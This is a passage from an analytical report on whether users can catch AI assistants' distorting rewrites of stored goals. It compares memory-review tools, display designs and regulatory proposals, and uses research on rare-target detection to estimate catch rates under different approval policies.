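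| Average per task | Semantic Commit | Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 4 min 7 s |
| All edits | 5.83 | 3.5 |
| Edits the participant triggered one at a time | 4 | 0.65 |

Nine of the 12 participants said that Semantic Commit gave them more control, and nine said it was better at identifying conflicts. The participants spent more time and made more decisions but didn't report a significantly higher workload, though a study of 12 people could easily have missed a moderate difference. One found the confirmation steps "overkill" when there were only a few conflicts.

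The study is weaker evidence about detecting conflicts. Vaithilingam and colleagues counted an update as successful if the participant finished it in time, so their completion rates don't show how many real conflicts people resolved. Five participants also skipped parts of the list that Semantic Commit hadn't flagged, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that an item was fine. Any assistant that asks only about the changes it classifies as important carries the same risk.

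Semantic Commit could prevent one kind of distorting rewrite. If the marathon user writes in May, "I'm definitely doing the marathon", the tool could flag the condition about the knee and ask whether it still applies, whereas a simpler system would overwrite it. But the tool reacts to new information, so it has nothing to check when background synthesis drops the condition by shortening a sentence. If the user then mentions a sore knee in August, the tool would find no conflict, because a sore knee is consistent with the remaining note, "managing a knee injury".

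### Other ways to make memory visible

*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana and Gutierrez, 2023) is an early design that went further than today's memory pages in one respect. It shows each part of a conversation as an object on the screen that users can edit, hide, delete or drag into another chat. Users can also have the model summarise several objects. Clicking on the summary brings back the original conversation, which is close to having a source quote. Huang and colleagues left user tests for later work, so it is unknown whether people would click. Few users of browser warnings or permission messages clicked a link to see the details.

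The largest trial of memory review is *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which began with interviews of 12 developers who use AI coding agents. The developers kept instructions for the agents in text files. As the files grew, the developers rarely read them in full and couldn't tell which rules the agent followed. The tool therefore has the agent propose each memory, and the developer can edit it before it is saved. The agent also reports which memories it uses for each task.

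In an experiment with 132 people, MemoSync users performed significantly better on programming tasks than people who had automatic memory or a plain memory file. On average, their idea of what the agent remembered also matched its actual memory most closely. In an exploratory analysis, this came mainly from more accurate monitoring. MemoSync users also checked and corrected much more, but didn't report a higher workload.

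This is the best evidence so far that people can review an assistant's memory and benefit from it. However, MemoSync combines several features, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of approving each memory. Programmers also find out fairly soon when a wrong rule breaks their code. Zhang and colleagues also had nine developers use the tool in their own projects for a week, and the reviewing fitted into their daily work. Consent fatigue could take longer than that to appear.

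In MemoSync, users also choose whether a memory applies to the person, one project or one session. A similar choice would suit passing remarks about goals. The user who couldn't face the gym one week could limit the remark to that week, so that the assistant doesn't record it as a general dislike of strength training.

*MemLens* (2026) uses a study assistant to demonstrate screens that show how the system values and stores each memory and which memories it uses in an answer. If the marathon user could see that the remark about the knee had a low value, they could stop the system from dropping it. The demonstration used more than 2,000 sessions with a simulated student, so it isn't evidence that real students would look at the screens.

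Xu and colleagues tested a prototype that has users set rules in advance so that they don't have to review most items individually. Users choose from 15 categories of information, such as health or finances, and the system keeps matching conversations out of memory. The 15 participants found this more usable and trustworthy than managing saved items afterwards, and valued setting it up once, at the start.

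But a privacy rule can leave the assistant's record of a goal incomplete. By default, every category is switched on and the system deletes a protected conversation after 24 hours. If it classified the March message about the knee as health information, it would keep the condition out of memory and then delete the user's original words. A later chat about running shoes could still enter memory, so the assistant would learn about the marathon without the reason for calling it off.

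### Asking for the user's answer first

One way to counter automation bias is *cognitive forcing*, which makes people commit to an answer, or at least think about the question, before they accept the machine's answer. Vaithilingam and colleagues cite two studies of it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that it can reduce overreliance on AI advice when people make decisions, and de Jong and colleagues used partial explanations for the same purpose in 2025.

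Vaithilingam and colleagues count Semantic Commit's required approval as cognitive forcing. That label seems too strong, because people can click "resolve" without forming an opinion. A stricter version would have users answer a question such as "What would make you call off the marathon?" before they saw the new wording. If a user answered "my knee", the user and the software could both check whether the proposed record included that condition.

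The user would answer before seeing the new wording, so they would have no altered answer to defend. A partial explanation could be even shorter, such as "This edit removes one of your conditions", and leave the user to work out which.

Neither study tested stored goals. Typing an answer also takes longer than pressing a button, and users would soon resent doing it for every edit. The user may also not think of the knee on a day when it feels fine. Asking for a typed answer would make most sense for the few rewrites that delete a condition or a priority, with the March sentence shown after the user answers.

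### Four ways to show the marathon rewrite

Suppose the assistant proposes replacing the record with "Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury". It could show the new text alone, a diff, or a diff with the March sentence quoted as the source. It could also preview how its advice would change by answering a sample question, such as "My knee has been sore since Sunday. What should I do?", once from the March sentence and once from the new record. The first answer would suggest resting and reconsidering the race, and the second would suggest ice and cycling.

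| Display | Evidence | Effort for the user | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | In the choice blindness experiments, people caught 9 to 50 percent of altered answers | One sentence to read | The description is flattering and roughly true, so the user approves it |
| Diff | Wu and Masson: people counted changes far more accurately. Laban and colleagues: they kept out 23.4 percent of inaccurate marked edits | Two versions to compare | The edit looks like tidying, and earlier losses don't appear |
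| Diff with source quote | Indirect. In the InkSync trial, people kept out 43.5 percent when they also got warnings and help with checking | Two versions and the original sentence | The user skips the quote, or assumes that the assistant has already taken it into account |
| Preview of advice | Indirect. Vaithilingam and colleagues: half the participants always checked the effect on other items first | Two short answers to read | The chosen question doesn't involve the lost condition |

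The preview is the most direct test for a distorting rewrite, which is defined by what the user would say after seeing its consequences. It also requires the least interpretation by the user. A user may not see why "managing a knee injury" is worse than "only if my knee holds up", but they will know whether they want to be told to keep training.

Choosing the question for the preview is difficult. If the assistant previewed its advice about shoes, the two answers would be almost identical, and the user would approve the change with more confidence than before. A model that gave little weight to the condition when it wrote the summary may also fail to choose a question that tests it. Software could help by searching the source quote for words such as "if", "unless" and "first", then prompting the model to invent a situation in which that part of the sentence matters. A language model's answers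 also vary from one run to the next, so some differences in a preview would be due to chance.

A source quote is easier to provide and more reliable, since the software only has to store a sentence. It would probably work best as the standard display for changes to goals, with previews for edits that remove a condition. For routine changes, such as a new shoe size, the software could show a plain diff or skip the approval request.

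### What a law on editable memory would leave unsolved

Companies might not add such displays voluntarily. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose that governments regulate what users of AI agents can see and do on the screen. Precedents include laws that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. After analysing 22 systems, they identify six features that regulators could require, including a memory that users can inspect and edit.

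They argue that users should be able to correct any private information or wrong inferences in memory. They also want regulators to stop companies from hiding the controls deep in a settings menu, for example by limiting the number of clicks needed to reach them. Such a limit could help people like those in the survey by Xu and colleagues who struggled to find the controls for deleting memories.

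But the right to edit a record doesn't help users notice that it needs editing. The marathon user could open the page in June, read "Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury" and leave it as it is. The proposal, as Feng and colleagues describe it, doesn't require notifying users of a change or showing them the old wording or their original words. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already let at least some users read and edit stored memories, so a law that required only this might change little about how they handle rewrites.

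Feng and colleagues recommend regulating first where companies have the least incentive to act on their own. By that standard, a history of changes with source quotes would deserve more attention from regulators than the edit button, which companies have already chosen to add.

Regulators would also have to check that the page matches what the assistant uses, since a summary can leave things out. Feng and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes and outside evaluators test whether required features work as expected. For example, an evaluator could restore the condition about the knee, wait for the next background synthesis, and ask the assistant about a sore knee. Feng and colleagues also call for tests of how new rules affect users, in case the rules backfire, as the law on cookie banners did.

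A rule requiring companies to keep source quotes would create a conflict if a user later wanted to delete one. The sentence from March, for example, contains information about the user's health and children. The law would have to let the user delete it, and the assistant should then ask them to restate the goal, because it would no longer have a quote to check its next rewrite against.

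## An estimate of how many distorting rewrites approval would catch

Nobody has measured how many distorting rewrites users would catch if an assistant asked them to approve changes. A rough calculation suggests they would catch about 2 in 10 if the assistant asked about every change to memory, and about 4 or 5 in 10 if it asked only about changes to goals. Other defensible assumptions give results from almost none to about 7 in 10.

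### Four steps to a catch

For approval to stop a distorting rewrite, the assistant has to show the change, and the user has to read it, recognise the distortion, and reject or repair it. The chance of a catch is the product of the chances of these four steps, where each chance applies only to rewrites that got through the step before:

chance of a catch = shown × read × recognised × rejected or repaired

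Suppose an assistant makes 200 changes to its memory of a user in a year, and 10 of them distort a goal. The assistant asks the user to approve every change, so the chance that it asks about a distortion is 1. The user reads half of the requests, recognises 40 percent of the distortions they read, and rejects 80 percent of those they recognise. The user therefore catches 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the distortions, or about 1.6 of the 10.

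Suppose that 40 of the 200 changes concern goals, including all 10 distortions, and the assistant asks only about those. With so few requests, the user might read 90 percent, recognise 60 percent of the distortions they read, and reject 90 percent of those. The product rises to 0.49, so the user catches about 4.9 of the 10 distortions. But the assistant first has to work out which changes concern goals. If it identifies only 80 percent of them, the user catches about 3.9.

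All these inputs are assumptions, but some trials measured the last three steps together. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands and in the InkSync trial, people stopped between 14 and 44 percent of the bad items. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The first estimate, 16 percent, is in line with these results, but the second, 49 percent, is higher than all of them. The second estimate assumes that people review their own goals more carefully than they review commands or someone else's text, which is plausible but untested.

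### Which assumption matters most

Halving any of the four chances halves the result, so the most important assumption is the one with the widest range of defensible values. The table varies one input at a time, starting from the estimate of 3.9 distorting rewrites caught.

| Step | Assumed chance | Defensible range | Distortions caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 to 4.9 |
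| Read | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 2.2 to 4.1 |
| Recognised | 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 5.2 |
| Rejected or repaired | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 2.2 to 4.1 |

The recognition rate affects the estimate most. Its low value is close to the 9 percent of swaps that people caught in Wu's choice blindness experiment. Its high value assumes a display that makes the loss obvious, such as a source quote with the missing condition marked. The user catches about 0.1 of the 10 distortions with every input at its low value and about 7.2 with every input at its high value.

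A company might try to improve recognition by showing users only the changes that a language model flags as suspicious. This would probably lower the first chance, because models are bad at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested models on AI-written clinical notes and tried five kinds of remedy for missed omissions, none of which gave usable results. By contrast, the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors. Asking users about every change to a goal therefore seems safer than letting a model decide which changes look harmful.

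### Why people miss rare distortions

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a similar pattern: misses rose from 10 to 31 percent as the share of images with a tool fell from 50 to 2 percent.

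*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes two common explanations for the effect. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report one. People reviewing memory changes may well do both.

An experiment on judging single images is a little closer to reviewing one memory change at a time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who classified blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells on average, even though the researchers had told them how common such cells were.

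Training doesn't remove the problem. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) studied it in a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. But the effect may be weaker when people take their time. Fleck and Mitroff cite a radiology study that found no significant effect, and note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Few people would spend that long on a memory request.

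Distortions may be especially easy to miss because they take many forms. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people looked for specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When the targets from the broad categories were rarer, people missed 37.5 percent of them but only 5 percent of the specific objects. "Anything wrong with this goal" is a very broad category. Asking the user to check whether any conditions had disappeared might work better.

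Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to count milder cases as examples of what they are looking for. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback explains which effect occurs. Users of an assistant get little feedback on their approvals, so their reaction is hard to predict.

In the estimate above, distortions make up 5 percent of the requests when the assistant asks about everything, but 25 percent when it asks only about goals. This higher share is one reason to assume better recognition in the second case. An assistant that makes fewer distortions could therefore make its users worse at spotting them, because they would be rarer. Suppose the number of distortions fell from 10 to 5 and recognition fell from 0.6 to 0.5. The user would catch a smaller share, but the improvement would still help, because about 3.4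 distortions would get through instead of 6.1.

### When less checking is reasonable

Even a user who never got tired or careless might let some distortions through, because checking takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models a worker who tries to minimise the total time lost to errors. If finding an error takes k minutes on average, repairing it takes r minutes, and missing it loses c minutes later, the worker should let errors through at a rate of k / (c − r). As the AI improves, the worker checks less and this rate stays the same, until errors become so rare that checking isn't worthwhile.

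Suppose it takes half a minute to find a distortion and another half minute to repair it, and the user expects to lose 20 minutes to each one they miss. Distortions that get through would then make up 0.5 / 19.5, or about 2.6 percent, of changes. That is about 5 of the 10 distortions over 200 requests, but only about 1 over 40 requests. Asking only about goals therefore helps even a perfectly rational user, because each check is more likely to find something.

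The user also has to know how often the assistant gets things wrong. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, not people. When a reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked far less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of documents, compared with none when it was told the true rate. After months of harmless memory updates, a user could also come to underestimate the error rate and check less.

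### Ways to catch more

An undo button may help people who approve a change too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff let half their participants correct the previous answer by pressing a key. The miss rate in this group stayed at 10 percent even when only 2 percent of the images contained a tool. Many participants had evidently seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. In later experiments with realistic X-rays of luggage, however, the option to correct answers didn't eliminate the rise in misses when targets were rare. An undo button also can't help a user who never notices the distortion.

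Another method is to plant targets and tell people afterwards whether they found them. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), this raised detection of the real targets from 68.0 to 75.6 percent without causing more false alarms. In another, it didn't help people find a type of target that was never planted. An assistant would therefore have to plant the kinds of distortion it actually makes.

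Planting false versions of users' own goals might change those goals, as altered answers did in the choice blindness experiments. Using an invented person's goals would be safer.

A company could also warn users that they are probably missing distortions. Kunar and colleagues told some participants that they were missing about 40 percent of the cancers in a set of mammograms, twice as many as most people. These participants then missed fewer cancers, but they also reported more that weren't there, and they got no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. A similar warning about memory could make users reject more distortions but also more legitimate updates.

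### Approving a large change in small steps

The calculation leaves out a kind of damage that approval can let through even if the user reads every request. Suppose the assistant rewrites the March sentence five times and asks for approval each time:

1. "Wants to run an October marathon if their knee holds up; kids come first"
2. "Plans to run an October marathon, knee permitting; family is a priority"
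3. "Training for an October marathon; keeping an eye on knee; family matters"
4. "Marathon runner; managing knee trouble; values family"
5. "Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury"

Each version is close to the one before, so a user could reasonably approve all five. None of the five would then count as a distorting rewrite, although the user would reject the last version if they saw it beside their original words. A company could report that users had approved every change and that no single change was bad.

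*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which studies how errors build up in long tasks, defines drift as "divergence from an explicit reference". The natural reference for a stored goal is the source quote. Suppose a user compares each version with the previous one and has a 10 percent chance of objecting each time. The chance of at least one objection over five rewrites is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. If the user instead compares each version with the source quote, the difference grows with every rewrite. If the chances of objecting are then 10, 20, 35, 50 and 60 percent, the chance of at least one objection is 91 percent.

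These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that each review is independent of the earlier ones. In practice, a user who has approved earlier versions may be less likely to object to a later one.

### Four policies

The same method can be used to roughly compare four policies. As before, there are 40 changes to goals in a year, of which 10 are distortions and 30 are legitimate updates. The first two policies use the chances given earlier.

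Under the third, the assistant announces the goal changes it identifies and lets the user undo them. The user reads 70 percent of the notices, roughly as in the login experiment, and recognises 60 percent of the distortions in those notices. They undo half of the distortions they recognise, which is more than the login results suggest, because pressing a button is easier than changing a password.

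Under the fourth, the user gets a monthly review of every goal beside their original words. They open half of the reviews, and each change stays in the review until they have seen it. They recognise 70 percent of the distortions and repair 80 percent of those.

Users will also mistake some legitimate updates for distortions. The table uses an assumed rate of 5 percent of the updates they read when the assistant asks about everything, and 10 percent under the other policies, where they are more alert. They act on these mistakes as often as on real distortions.

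| Policy | Messages a year | Distortions caught, out of 10 | Legitimate goal updates wrongly refused or reversed, out of 30 | When a caught distortion stops affecting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 200 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Before it starts |
| Approve goal changes only | 32 | 3.9 | 1.9 | Before it starts |
| Notify and allow undo | 32 | 1.7 | 0.8 | When the user reads the notice |
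| Monthly review against the user's words | 12 | 5.1 | 2.2 | After about six weeks on average |

Asking the user to approve every change does worst, even though it sends the most requests. It would also lead the user to refuse about three accurate changes unrelated to goals.

The monthly review catches the most, partly because it doesn't depend on the assistant to identify which changes matter. Its lead also comes partly from the assumption that the source quote improves recognition. With the 60 percent recognition assumed for approval, it would catch 4.4. If half of users open every review and the other half never open one, the average falls to 2.8. The six-week delay is also long for a user who is following the wrong training plan.

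Approval also leaves goals out of date while they wait for an answer. If users take three days on average to respond, asking about goal changes delays 24 legitimate updates by an average of three days each. Approval catches about 2.2 more distortions than notices and undo, so each extra catch comes with about half a wrongly refused update and 11 of these delays. That is probably worthwhile for a condition that protects an injured knee, but not for a goal to read more novels.

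The default for unread requests could change the comparison substantially. The table counts unread requests as approved. If the old wording stayed instead, asking about every change would appear to stop 6.6 of the 10 distortions. But it would also block more than half of the legitimate goal updates, most of them without the user having considered them.

Combining policies can catch more errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food assistance payments, assumes that AI flags 80 percent of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80 percent of the errors it flags. When the AI flagged 60 percent instead, reviewing only the flagged cases let 17 jurisdictions meet their error target. Adding ordinary review, which could find errors the AI had missed, raised this to 25. For stored goals, approval of goal changes plus a monthly review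 would catch about 7 of the 10 distortions if missing one at first did not make the user more likely to miss it again. The real figure would probably be lower, since the same person would do both checks.
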